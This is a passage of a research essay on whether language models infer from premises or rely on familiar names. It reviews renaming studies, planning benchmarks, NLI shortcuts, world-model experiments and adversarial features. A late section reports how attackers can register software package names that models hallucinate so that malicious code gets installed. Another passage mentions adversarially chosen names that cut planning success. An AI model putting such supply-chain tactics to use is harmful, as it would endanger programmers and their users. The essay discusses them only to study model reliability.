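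Liu and colleagues then used renaming to improve the models' answers. Since the verb phrases decide the answer, a question about lions and hay has the same answer as one about horses and oats. They had each model generate about ten replacements that made the premise true, answer the question for each, and average the results. GPT-3.5's overall score rose from 24 to 36 and Llama 3's from 37 to 51. On the pairs where opinion and label disagreed, the scores rose from 0 to 10 for GPT-3.5 and from 0 to 24 for Llama 3, but they fell on the rest. The models still rely on what they take to be true, but the method chooses cases where this is more likely to lead to the right answer.

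### Real and invented articles

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and better controlled test. It uses the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, with 12 questions on each. Every article has ten fictitious variants with invented people, places and organisations, and new numbers and dates. Rules keep the variants coherent. For example, if an article reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up, and events must stay in the same order. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the material, and 15 people spent about 200 hours checking it and changed almost half of the questions or answers.

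In one variant, the country of Velanthor gains its freedom in 1938, and the Sovereign Pact Stability Council forms in 1949. The question is how many years passed in between. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a small model, answered 9. A version of it that reasons before answering gave the correct answer, 11.

The questions come in four kinds: finding a stated fact, arithmetic, reasoning about time, and other inferences. For each kind, some answers change when the names and numbers do, and some stay the same. The rest of the questions ask for something the article doesn't provide, and the right response is to say so. The last column of the table covers only the non-numerical inference questions whose answers change.

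| Model | Real articles, % correct | Fictitious articles, % correct | Change on these inference questions, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67 | 92.30 | −9.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67 | 90.28 | −11.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75 | 88.80 | −10.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.75 | 87.65 | −11.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 89.08 | 86.34 | −10.4 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87.25 | 85.91 | −8.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92 | 75.61 | −7.4 |
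| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.25 | 76.88 | −12.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.25 | 66.42 | −15.7 |

All nine models did worse on the fictitious articles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 3.37 percentage points of accuracy, but its error rate rose from 4.33% to 7.70%, which is 1.78 times as high. About two-thirds of its loss came from questions whose answers change, which make up a third of the total. Some changes also cancel out in the overall figures. Sonnet got 5.5% of the fictitious versions wrong when it had answered the real ones correctly, and 2.1% of the real versions wrong when it had answered the fictitious ones correctly.

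The models rarely ignored the altered text and repeated facts they had memorised. Among wrong answers to reasoning questions with changing answers, only 1.0% to 3.2%, depending on the model, matched the answer for the real article. To check whether the invented names had failed to prompt the models to recall the memorised facts, Tighidet and colleagues restored the real names for four models and changed only the numbers and dates. The rate was still between 2.0% and 3.2%.

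Memory could still matter in a way that this measure can't detect. With the real article, the text and the model's memory agree, so a correct answer from memory looks the same as one from reading. Part of the gap may therefore come from memory helping the models when the subject is real, rather than from invented names hurting them. But if that were the whole explanation, the models should also do worse with invented names on questions whose answers stay the same, since they could remember those answers too. Only three of the nine models did significantly worse on those questions.

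Some of the loss may come from difficulty with retrieving facts rather than with inference. On questions that only require finding a stated fact, all nine models did worse when the fact had changed, six of them significantly. GPT-OSS-120B lost 7.8 points on these questions and 8.0 on reasoning questions whose answers changed, so it may mainly have trouble locating or reproducing unfamiliar material. Sonnet lost 3.1 points on finding facts, which could be chance, and 7.8 on reasoning, so its difficulty seems to have more to do with inference. However, each combination of question and answer type has only 100 questions. The 95% confidence interval for Sonnet's 9.6-point loss runs from 4.6 to 15.1.

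A faulty template could also produce losses of this kind. If its formula for an answer is wrong but happens to give the right result for the original article, a model's correct answers to the variants may be marked wrong. One audit found subtle problems in about 1.4% of the questions, which the researchers corrected.

### Names, numbers and extra reasoning

The main comparison changes numbers and dates as well as names, so it can't show how much of the loss is due to the names. Tighidet and colleagues tested the two changes separately on three models, using 400 questions whose answers stay the same. Changing only the names lowered OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score by 3.8 points, while changing only the numbers and dates had no clear effect. Qwen3.5-35B lost 4.5 points when only the numbers and dates changed and showed no clear loss when only the names did. Neither change alone had a detectable effect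 on OLMo-3-7B-Think. Sonnet wasn't part of this comparison, so its losses may be due to either change.

Most models were slightly less accurate when only some of the names and numbers were replaced than when all of them were. Sonnet's accuracy fell to 91.88% with 80% replaced, then rose to 92.30% with all of them replaced. Five of the other six models tested this way showed a similar small recovery. These recoveries are all under one point and could be chance. If they are real, one possible explanation is that a partly altered article contradicts what a model has learned about the things it still recognises, a conflict that disappears once everything is fictitious.

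Reasoning before answering made the models more accurate but no less sensitive to the change in names. OLMo-3-7B-Think beat OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by 15.0 points on reasoning questions about real articles and by 12.6 on fictitious ones. Raising GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning effort from low to medium increased its accuracy from 90.75% to 94.25% on real articles and from 87.65% to 89.90% on fictitious ones. Both scores fell again at high effort, and accuracy remained lower on fictitious articles at every setting. The main results come from prompts that asked for an answer without an explanation, with the GPT-OSS models at low effort, so they probably understate how accurate such models can be.

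### Plans and games with meaningless names

Planning tasks provide much stronger evidence of robustness. Each task lists some objects, their starting arrangement, a goal and the available actions, along with when each action is possible and what it changes. For instance, a truck can drive from Paris to London only if it is in Paris and a road connects the two cities. The task description fully determines whether a sequence of actions reaches the goal, so a program can check every plan, and the names don't affect the logic.

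In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) created 360 new tasks of eight types, then replaced the name of every action, relation and object with a random string.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
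| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu (a conventional planner) | 234 | 234 | none |

GPT-4.1 solved no tasks without meaningful names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 without them, almost as many as the best conventional planner, whose method doesn't use the meanings of names. Some of the tasks required plans of several hundred steps. Sensitivity to names didn't always decrease as planning ability improved. GPT-5 solved more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro when the names were meaningful, but lost a larger share of them when they weren't.

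A model can still recognise a familiar type of puzzle when the names change. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often did so from the structure alone. It recognised four of the eight types, including Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a grid, and never recognised the other four. Changing the names reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 on the recognised types and from 141 to 134 on the others. If it had relied on remembering similar puzzles, it should have lost many more on the types it didn't recognise.

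Gemini 3.1 Pro produced much longer reasoning for the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. So part of the effect of unfamiliar names may be extra computation, which a count of correct answers doesn't measure.

In at least one study, a model did worse when the names changed. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the relations in block-stacking tasks. The model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with every relation renamed. It never declined to answer, but more of its plans contained badly formed actions or actions that weren't possible at that point.

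The choice of new names matters too. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) tested this in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*. They gave four models the rules of 35 games, written in a logical language, and five successive moves, then asked for the resulting position. They compared the games' ordinary names with three kinds of replacement names. The table gives the percentage of positions each model got exactly right.

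| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings | "term1", "term2" and so on | Unrelated words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 64.3 | 58.3 | 52.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.9 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

All four models did worst with unrelated words. The researchers had picked nouns they considered neutral, such as "chair" and "forest", but they think the words' meanings conflicted with the rules of the games and led the models to make mistakes. That seems plausible, because real words are as easy to tell apart as random strings, so mixing up similar names can't explain why the models did worse with real words. Such mix-ups may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with "term1" and "term2" than with random strings.

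Ordinary names can mislead as well. In a game called *farmers*, the written rules don't say that a player who buys one kind of goods loses the kind held before, though common sense would include this. When Świechowski and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the rules contained mistakes, it identified the omission. But when the task was to apply the rules as written, the models behaved as if the missing rule were there. The resulting positions don't follow from the stated rules, though a reader might find the models' behavior sensible.

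Small losses also accumulate over successive moves. With "term1" and "term2" in place of ordinary names, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 8.9 points less accurate after one move and 18.1 points less accurate after ten. Names chosen to mislead can do more harm than random ones. Obadinma and Zhu (2026) report in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* that such names can cut planning success by more than 70%.

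The newest models in these comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, date from early 2026, so the comparisons don't show how sensitive today's strongest models are to changed names. *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) includes slightly newer models. Each problem describes small worlds using only the symbols P, Q, R and S, and the model must find a rule that explains why some objects carry a label. When some facts were hidden, GPT-5.4 found a rule compatible with the rest in 93.5% of problems. When all the facts were visible, the best model, Grok 4, found a correct rule in 50.7%. These scores show that models can infer a good deal from symbols without familiar meaning. They don't show how much the lack of meaning affects performance, because there is no version with ordinary names.

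### What familiarity contributes

These results make it hard to argue that models only retrieve familiar statements. Retrieval alone could not have let Gemini 3.1 Pro solve 231 renamed planning tasks, or let Sonnet answer 92% of questions about things that don't exist. But familiar referents still help, and test scores include that help. Someone who chose Sonnet for its score on real articles might see about one extra error in every 30 questions when using it on a company's internal documents about projects and products that no outsider has written about, and it could be one in ten on some kinds of inference.

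This bears on Moore's demand for assurance. When a model infers something correct about a familiar thing, assessors can't tell from the answer whether it came from the premise or from what the model had already learned. Both would give the same answer unless the premise departs from what is generally true, as with the premise that lions eat hay. Renaming helps assessors partly separate the two without looking inside the model, but it can't show which one the model used on a particular occasion.

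Nobody has yet explained how familiarity helps, but simple exposure doesn't seem to be the answer. Tighidet and colleagues counted how often the replaced names appeared in OLMo-3-7B-Think's training text and found no clear relation between that count and how much accuracy the model lost on an article. The correlation was −0.10, the opposite of the direction expected if the most familiar names helped most, and its confidence interval included zero. This is a second result that doesn't fit the idea that errors should concentrate on things with thin profiles. It isn't decisive, since all 100 articles were about famous topics and an average over an article's names is a crude measure of how much a model knows.

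Research on syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion, offers part of an explanation. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, who found that models learn content-independent ways of reasoning, but that these are entangled with knowledge about the world. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes similar evidence that one set of components inside a model carries out the steps of a syllogism, and that other components, which encode what is believable, can interfere. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably prevent this. According to *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), models often write out what looks like a logical argument but still judge the syllogism by whether its conclusion is plausible, for example by appealing to the fact that birds aren't cows.

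Interference from beliefs would explain McKenna and colleagues' results quite well, because their altered sentences conflicted with what the models had learned or were no longer supported by it. It would explain the results for the fictitious articles less well, since a model has no beliefs about Velanthor that could interfere with subtracting 1938 from 1949.

### The same words about different things

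So far the words have changed while the correct inference has stayed the same. A premise and a hypothesis can also share most of their words, or their topic, yet concern different things. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) studies how models handle such pairs. In the usual inference datasets, both sentences are taken to describe the same situation, as with the boats that sank in the Atlantic and the Pacific. The researchers call this convention *reference determinacy*.

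The convention causes trouble when people use such models to check facts. A search program returns passages that share words with a claim, but many of them are about something else. Chen and colleagues paired claims with sentences from Wikipedia and selected 1,143 pairs for which an older model had predicted an entailment or a contradiction, even though the sentence wasn't from the page that settled the claim. They then labelled the pairs themselves. In 905 pairs the sentence was irrelevant to the claim, and in 135 it was unclear whether the two were about the same thing. Only 66 were real contradictions and 37 real entailments.

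For example, one claim is that "Sabbir Khan made his directorial debut in 2001." The retrieved sentence reports that "he" made his directorial debut in 2009. This contradicts the claim if "he" is Khan and is irrelevant otherwise, so the correct answer is that the question is open, but the older model answered "contradiction". In another pair, the claim is about coal in Wales and the sentence is about rare-earth elements in an unnamed place. Coal isn't a rare-earth element, so the sentence is irrelevant even if the place is Wales, but the model again answered "contradiction".

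The researchers also trained a model on five standard collections combined. When it labeled one of these pairs a contradiction, it was right only 16% of the time. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the only large language model in the study, did better. It was right on 37% of the pairs it labeled contradictions and 57% of those it labeled entailments. Both figures come from pairs that another model had already gotten wrong, so they would be higher on ordinary material. Gemini 1.0 is also several generations old, and a current model may handle these cases much better.

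Training data seems to be part of the cause. Chen and colleagues removed training pairs that were labelled entailment or contradiction but had few words in common, since those labels probably depended on the convention. A model trained on the remaining pairs correctly recognised 69% of the irrelevant pairs, up from 54%. The same uncertainty affects people. In two collections, 100 annotators had relabelled each pair without being told to assume a shared situation. Almost half the pairs sampled from these collections left it unclear whether the sentences had the same subject, and annotators chose "neutral" more often for those pairs.

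A model could pass every renaming test without being able to tell whether two uses of a name refer to the same person. Suppose the premise and the hypothesis both mention a John Doe. Anyone who wants to rename them consistently must first decide whether they are the same man, since they should get the same new name only if they are. In a renaming test, this decision is made before the model sees the problem, so the model never has to make it.

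Developers face the same decision when they try to stop models from relying on familiar names. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes training models from scratch on text in which placeholders replace the names of people, places and events. A program then masks the names in each question and restores them in the answer. Such a model can't draw on facts about Helsinki, because it has never connected any to the name. But if the program gives both John Does the same placeholder, the model will combine what the text reports about two different men, and its conclusion may be false even if every step is valid. To prevent this, someone has to know which words share a referent, which requires much less than knowing what the referent is. A reader who knows that "he" is Sabbir Khan can see the contradiction between 2001 and 2009 without knowing anything else about him.

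## Can a model answer correctly while representing the wrong thing?

Renaming works as a test because the premise and a model's memory usually lead to the same answer, and changing the names separates them. Many other pairs of properties coincide in this way. Suppose two models rely on different properties of the questions, and call D the set of questions on which their answers differ. If their accuracies on a test are f and g, these can't be further apart than the share of the test that falls in D:

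|f − g| ≤ P(D).

If one question in a thousand belongs to D, the models differ on about ten questions in a test of 10,000. A score of 90% on that test has a random error of about 30 questions either way, so the scores don't reveal this difference. But if a third of users' later questions belong to D, one model could be up to 33 percentage points less accurate than the other.

### Shortcuts in inference datasets

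For *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Adam Poliak and colleagues trained classifiers on inference datasets after removing every premise, which left no way to tell whether the remaining sentence followed from it. On the dataset that Bowman and colleagues had built from photo captions, the classifier still chose the right label 69% of the time, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues independently found the same problem that year and traced much of it to the habits of the workers who wrote the sentences. To write an entailed sentence, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" or "outdoors". Their contradictions often contained "nobody" or "sleeping". A classifier could use these words to predict the label without representing whether one sentence followed from the other.

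In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen looked for shortcuts that use both sentences. One is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. When this rule applies in MNLI, it is right about nine times out of ten. It fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor". Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs for which such rules always predict entailment, and half of those predictions are wrong. Moore's example of the artist who may or may not have slept is one of the pairs. Models trained on MNLI, including BERT, got nearly all the real entailments right and scored far below 50% on the rest.

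A 2020 follow-up, *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together*, shows that models with similar test scores can generalize very differently. McCoy, Junghyun Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, varying only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. On ordinary MNLI questions, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested whether the copies could tell that swapping a sentence's subject and object changes its meaning, using pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The worst copy got none of these pairs right and the best got 66%.

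These particular shortcuts are mostly in the past. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, point out that models tend to pick up accidental patterns when developers fine-tune them on a labelled dataset, and people now mostly use language models without training them on a single task. But the 100 copies of BERT illustrate a problem that isn't specific to labelled sentences.

### Underspecification

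Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022). A training procedure is *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on new data from the same source. Arbitrary details, such as the random starting values, then determine which one a developer gets.

One of their illustrations is a simple epidemic model, in which the early growth of infections depends only on the difference between the infection rate and the recovery rate. Suppose we want to use case counts from the first weeks to tell the following two diseases apart.

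| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| New infections per infected person per day, at first | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Average days of infection | 10 | 5 |
| Early doubling time | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |
| Share of population infected at the peak | 30% | 15% |
| Share infected by the end | 94% | 80% |

Both diseases fit the early data equally well, because 0.3 − 1/10 and 0.4 − 1/5 are both 0.2. More precise counts from the same weeks wouldn't help much to tell them apart, but a different kind of data would, such as how long individual patients stay infectious.

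D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks trained several times with different random starting values. Networks that detected diabetic eye disease equally well in photos from familiar cameras varied much more in performance on photos from a type of camera missing from the training data. The networks already differed before they were tested on the new camera type, but the ordinary test contained too few photos that would have exposed those differences.

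### Taxi rides with detours

The researchers who found shortcuts in inference datasets had guessed what the shortcuts might be. Without such a guess, it is harder to tell what a model has learned. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore chose a case where the correct structure is completely known, the street map of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments. The models that predicted taxis' turns but failed on detours come from this study and were trained on routes between taxi pickup and drop-off points.

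Predicting legal turns almost perfectly is weak evidence that a model has a correct map, and the researchers use a game to explain why. Players drop disks into a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

A better test covers more than one move. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible from there. The table gives each model's score on this test, where 1 is perfect. To test the effect of detours, the researchers let each model plan a ride but sometimes replaced its chosen turn with a random legal one. The last four columns give the percentage of rides that stayed on real streets and reached the destination, at different probabilities of replacing each turn.

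| Training routes | Same-place score | No detours | 1% | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest routes with simulated traffic | 0.05 | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 |
| Random routes | 0.50 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

The first model handled detours worse than the 1% column suggests. The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 turns. If the test rides were similar, only about a third of them had any detour, so the model must have failed on nearly every ride that did. It had trained only on shortest paths, where giving good directions doesn't require knowing most of the map.

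The impossible streets and flyovers appeared even in the map reconstructed from the best of these models, which was trained on random routes. The researchers tested whether a correct map with occasional errors could explain this. They took routes from the true map and inserted errors at the model's rate. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

They also tested eight language models on an inference task in which three people sit in three seats, and statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" narrow down who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the statements settled the arrangement. But two different sets of statements can leave the same arrangements possible, and a solver should then accept the same further statements after either set. GPT-4 scored 0.21 out of 1 for this kind of consistency, and the best model scored 0.53. All eight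 models are from 2024 or earlier, so we can't infer from these scores how consistent today's models are. GPT-4's results do show that a model can solve every finished puzzle and still answer inconsistently before the arrangement is settled.

### Better training for the taxi model

An ordinary language model can look back at every earlier turn when it predicts the next one, so its training doesn't force it to summarise where the taxi is now. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) added a training goal that encourages such a summary. As well as predicting turns, the model had to form internal states that let a small second network predict the next state from only the current state and the next turn. The second network can do this only if the current state contains whatever matters about the route so far.

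The experiment used the random routes and a 75% chance of a detour at each turn. The model with the extra training completed 95% of rides and had a same-place score of 0.71, compared with 85% and 0.65 for an ordinarily trained model. The map reconstructed from the model with the extra training had only scattered, mostly local errors. A simpler method, training the model to predict several turns ahead, also reached 95% on detours but left the same-place score at 0.64. So robustness to detours doesn't guarantee that a model treats two routes to the same place alike.

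In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) tried a related method on the shortest routes. With a 1% chance of a detour, completed rides rose only from 69.2% to 73.3%. The same-place score rose from 0.108 to 0.143, while one of the scores for telling different places apart fell from 0.357 to 0.285. The two teams used different methods, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but in the 2024 study, too, replacing shortest routes with random ones made far more difference than any of these changes in method. Better training seems to help a model use varied routes, but it doesn't seem to do much to make up for a lack of them.

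### Planets and the law of gravity

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes an imaginary inventor who presents Emperor Rudolf II, Johannes Kepler's patron, with a mechanical neural network that predicts where planets will appear in the sky. One version of the machine fits curves directly to the observed positions, and another derives those curves from a geometric model of the planets' paths in space. Kepler's own model used ellipses, which Isaac Newton later derived from a force that also explains much else. Over a short enough time, curves, ellipses and forces can all give the same predictions.

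In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked which of these a model would learn from positions alone. They trained a model on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions. When it predicted one step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet hadn't moved.

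The researchers then fine-tuned this model to output the force on a planet, using the true force at only 1% of the points on each orbit. A model that already organised orbits by mass, position and velocity should need few examples, because force is a simple function of these. But the predicted forces were poor. In a larger experiment, the researchers had a program search for the formula that best fitted the predicted strength of the force. Newton's law is

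F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For five random samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). In three of the five, the force didn't depend on distance at all. It would be a mistake to take these formulas as descriptions of what the model computes. A search program has to return something even if no simple formula fits, so they are better evidence that the predictions followed no single law. The procedure itself can work: when the researchers gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times.

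A smaller test used o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading language models of mid-2025. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of those times, and had to predict the force at the other 440. Most of the results were poor. The prompt called the force values "outcomes" and didn't mention force, so the models may have known the physics but failed to recognise the problem.

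In the same study, researchers fine-tuned models trained on Othello games to output the current board. The boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the correct ones. This suggests that models may learn which moves are allowed rather than the full board. Training on moves does little to make a model distinguish two boards that allow the same next moves, though a player who wants to know who is winning has to distinguish them.

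### Can training produce Newton's law?

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the orbit model's failure to how it was set up. The model had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, so at the start of training it treated neighbouring positions as no more related than distant ones. Even after training, its codes for these symbols only roughly reflected the order of the coordinates. Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers instead, and added small random errors to the training positions so that the model would learn to recover from its own mistakes.

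These changes improved the predictions, but a model that could look back over 100 positions still didn't compute forces precisely. The researchers then let it see only the latest two. For a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a(t) is its acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last bends it towards the sun. A model with only two positions can get the first two terms directly, and what it still has to work out is the effect of the force. With a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

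A simple probe confirmed this. The first two rows of the table show R² values, the share of the variation in each quantity that the researchers could recover from the model's internal activity.

| | Sees 2 positions | Sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gravitational force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size and shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Prediction error | higher | lower |

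Changing the training did produce Newton's structure, but the resulting model made worse predictions. An assessor who chose between the two models by test score would have chosen the one that computes ellipses. That model isn't representing anything false, since planets do follow ellipses. But if a collision knocked a planet onto a new path, most of the planet's last hundred positions would lie on the old ellipse, whereas the formula above would still apply after two new observations. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would perform better in such unfamiliar situations. Their setup was simpler than the original, with a single time step and a sun of fixed mass.

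*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) proposes instead that the model already contained the correct physics and that fine-tuning it for the test destroyed it. A probe that left the model unchanged predicted the forces in our solar system much better than fine-tuning did. Its correlation with the true forces was above 0.85 for most planets, but only about 0.4 for Venus. This is a fair objection to the test, but it doesn't establish that the model used Newton's law. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the model that mainly encoded ellipses still had an R² of 0.9 for force, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95. Force and the shape of an orbit are so closely related that a model that encodes one will contain a good deal of information about the other.

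The newest attempt had mixed results. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained orbit models to report a planet's angular momentum as well as predict its position. Angular momentum depends on a planet's mass, distance and sideways speed, and stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, the added task reduced the average squared error in later positions from 0.86 to 0.14 (in units of the Earth-sun distance squared).

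Another change taught a model how its internal state should shift as the planet moves. Averaged over three runs, its position error fell from 0.20 to 0.14, but its orbits became less Newtonian: their angular momentum, which is constant in a real orbit, drifted by 0.73 on the researchers' scale instead of 0.45. The model did come closer to Newton in predicting the direction of the force. After fine-tuning on a few examples, it was the best at this, with an average score of 0.544 against 0.337 for the plain model, on a scale where 1 means exactly right and 0 means no relation.

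### Patterns that people can't see

A representation can also track something real that people have no concept for. The best evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a neural network misclassify them. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that the network is often responding to a pattern that does help predict the right answer.

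They define this for a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A *feature* f assigns a number to each image x, and it is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class:

E[y · f(x)] > 0.

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an opponent has made the worst possible small change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took photos from ten classes, altered each one slightly until a network assigned it to the next class on the list, and then labelled it as that class. A person looking at the resulting collection would see every cat labelled "deer" and every deer labelled "dog".

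They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photos. If it had learned what people see in the pictures, it would have labelled cats as deer and been wrong almost every time. It was right 44% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could only have learned this from the invisible changes, so the same patterns must also occur in ordinary photos and correlate with the correct classes.

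The philosopher Cameron Buckner discusses these results in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (2020) and asks whether science should investigate such patterns or whether they are merely artefacts of how neural networks process data. A pattern that people don't recognise may still be valuable, since science has often found regularities that nobody could perceive unaided. Moore takes up Buckner's call for a classification of these features.

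Assessors can easily misname what a model's internal patterns represent. A pattern that responds to photos of cats may actually stand for a texture that those photos contain and that someone can add to a photo of a truck. Assessors who record that the pattern stands for cats will still seem to be right on ordinary photos. The regularity involving the word "nobody" in the inference datasets was similar, except that people could understand it once they had noticed it.

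### Software packages that don't exist

Programmers build on *packages*, ready-made pieces of software that they install by name from public registries. When a language model writes code, it sometimes names a package that does not exist. For *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Joseph Spracklen and colleagues had 16 models produce 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript. Of the 2.23 million package names in this code, 19.7% referred to nothing, and these included 205,474 different invented names. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for models whose weights are public.

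An attacker can register one of these names and upload malicious software under it. Anyone who then runs code containing the name may install the attacker's program. Many of the names recur, which makes them easier to exploit. Spracklen and colleagues took prompts that had led to an invented name and repeated each one ten times, and 43% of the names came back every time. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so current rates may be quite different.

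Package names that a model invents usually follow the naming habits of real packages. A model that has learned what package names look like will write mostly correct ones, because the names that appeared often in its training data do exist. But when a task calls for a package that nobody has made, the model can write a name that looks right and refers to nothing.

The error also changes from a missing reference to a harmful one while the model's representations and the code it writes stay the same. Before the attacker registers the package name, the installation fails and the programmer notices. Afterwards, the name refers to the attacker's package, the installation succeeds, and checking that the package exists reveals no problem.

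### Are the mistakes unknown?

Moore claims that machines will make unknown mistakes unless we can interrogate their representations, and is right about the mistakes. The classifiers, the taxi model and the orbit model all did well on the tests their developers would normally have used, so the mistakes didn't show in their scores.

The "unless" is harder to defend. Researchers discovered most of these mistakes by watching what the models did when they removed the premises or forced detours, or by looking up package names in a registry. They didn't need to look inside a model, but someone had to think of each test. Anyone could have removed the premises from the collection by Bowman and colleagues when it appeared in 2015, but Poliak and Gururangan didn't publish their results until three years later. A mistake can therefore go unnoticed for years even if it is easy to test for, and we can't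 infer how many such mistakes are left from the number of tests a model has passed.

Examining the models' internals didn't reliably warn of these failures either. In the study by Vafa and colleagues, a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the shortest-route model 91% of the time, which looks like good evidence of a map, but the model completed only 8% of rides when each turn had a 10% chance of a detour. Researchers who examined the orbit model's internal activity still disagree about whether it contained the right physics. Even a programmer who understood a model's representations perfectly couldn't use them to determine which package names someone will register next week.

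Knowing what a model represents could give assessors a reason to choose one test over another. If they knew that an orbit model predicts by continuing ellipses, they could work out that it will go wrong after a collision, without having to simulate one or think of the case by chance. But they would have to know what the model relies on to make predictions, and reading a quantity off its internal activity doesn't show that the model uses it.

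## What would show what a representation stands for?

Vafa and colleagues could read a taxi's location from their model's internal activity, yet the model got lost after a few detours. Assessors therefore need more than a successful reading to tell what a pattern stands for. Suppose they suspect that a pattern in a model stands for dogs, and that the model uses it to judge whether a sentence entails "there is a dog". They could try to establish the following, roughly in order of difficulty.

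| Claim | Evidence | What the assessors may then do |
|---|---|---|
| The pattern carries information about dogs. | A probe can tell sentences about dogs from others. | read off dogs in sentences like those tested |
| The model uses this information. | Altering the pattern alters the answers about dogs. | explain some answers by the pattern |
| The pattern can be wrong about dogs. | It sometimes indicates a dog where there is none, and the answer is wrong as a result. | trace an error to the pattern |
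| It keeps its role on new kinds of input. | The same probe and the same alterations work on stories, negations or another language. | rely on the reading for those kinds of input too |
| Nothing else drives the answer. | The answer stays the same when everything except the pattern changes. | predict the answer from the pattern |

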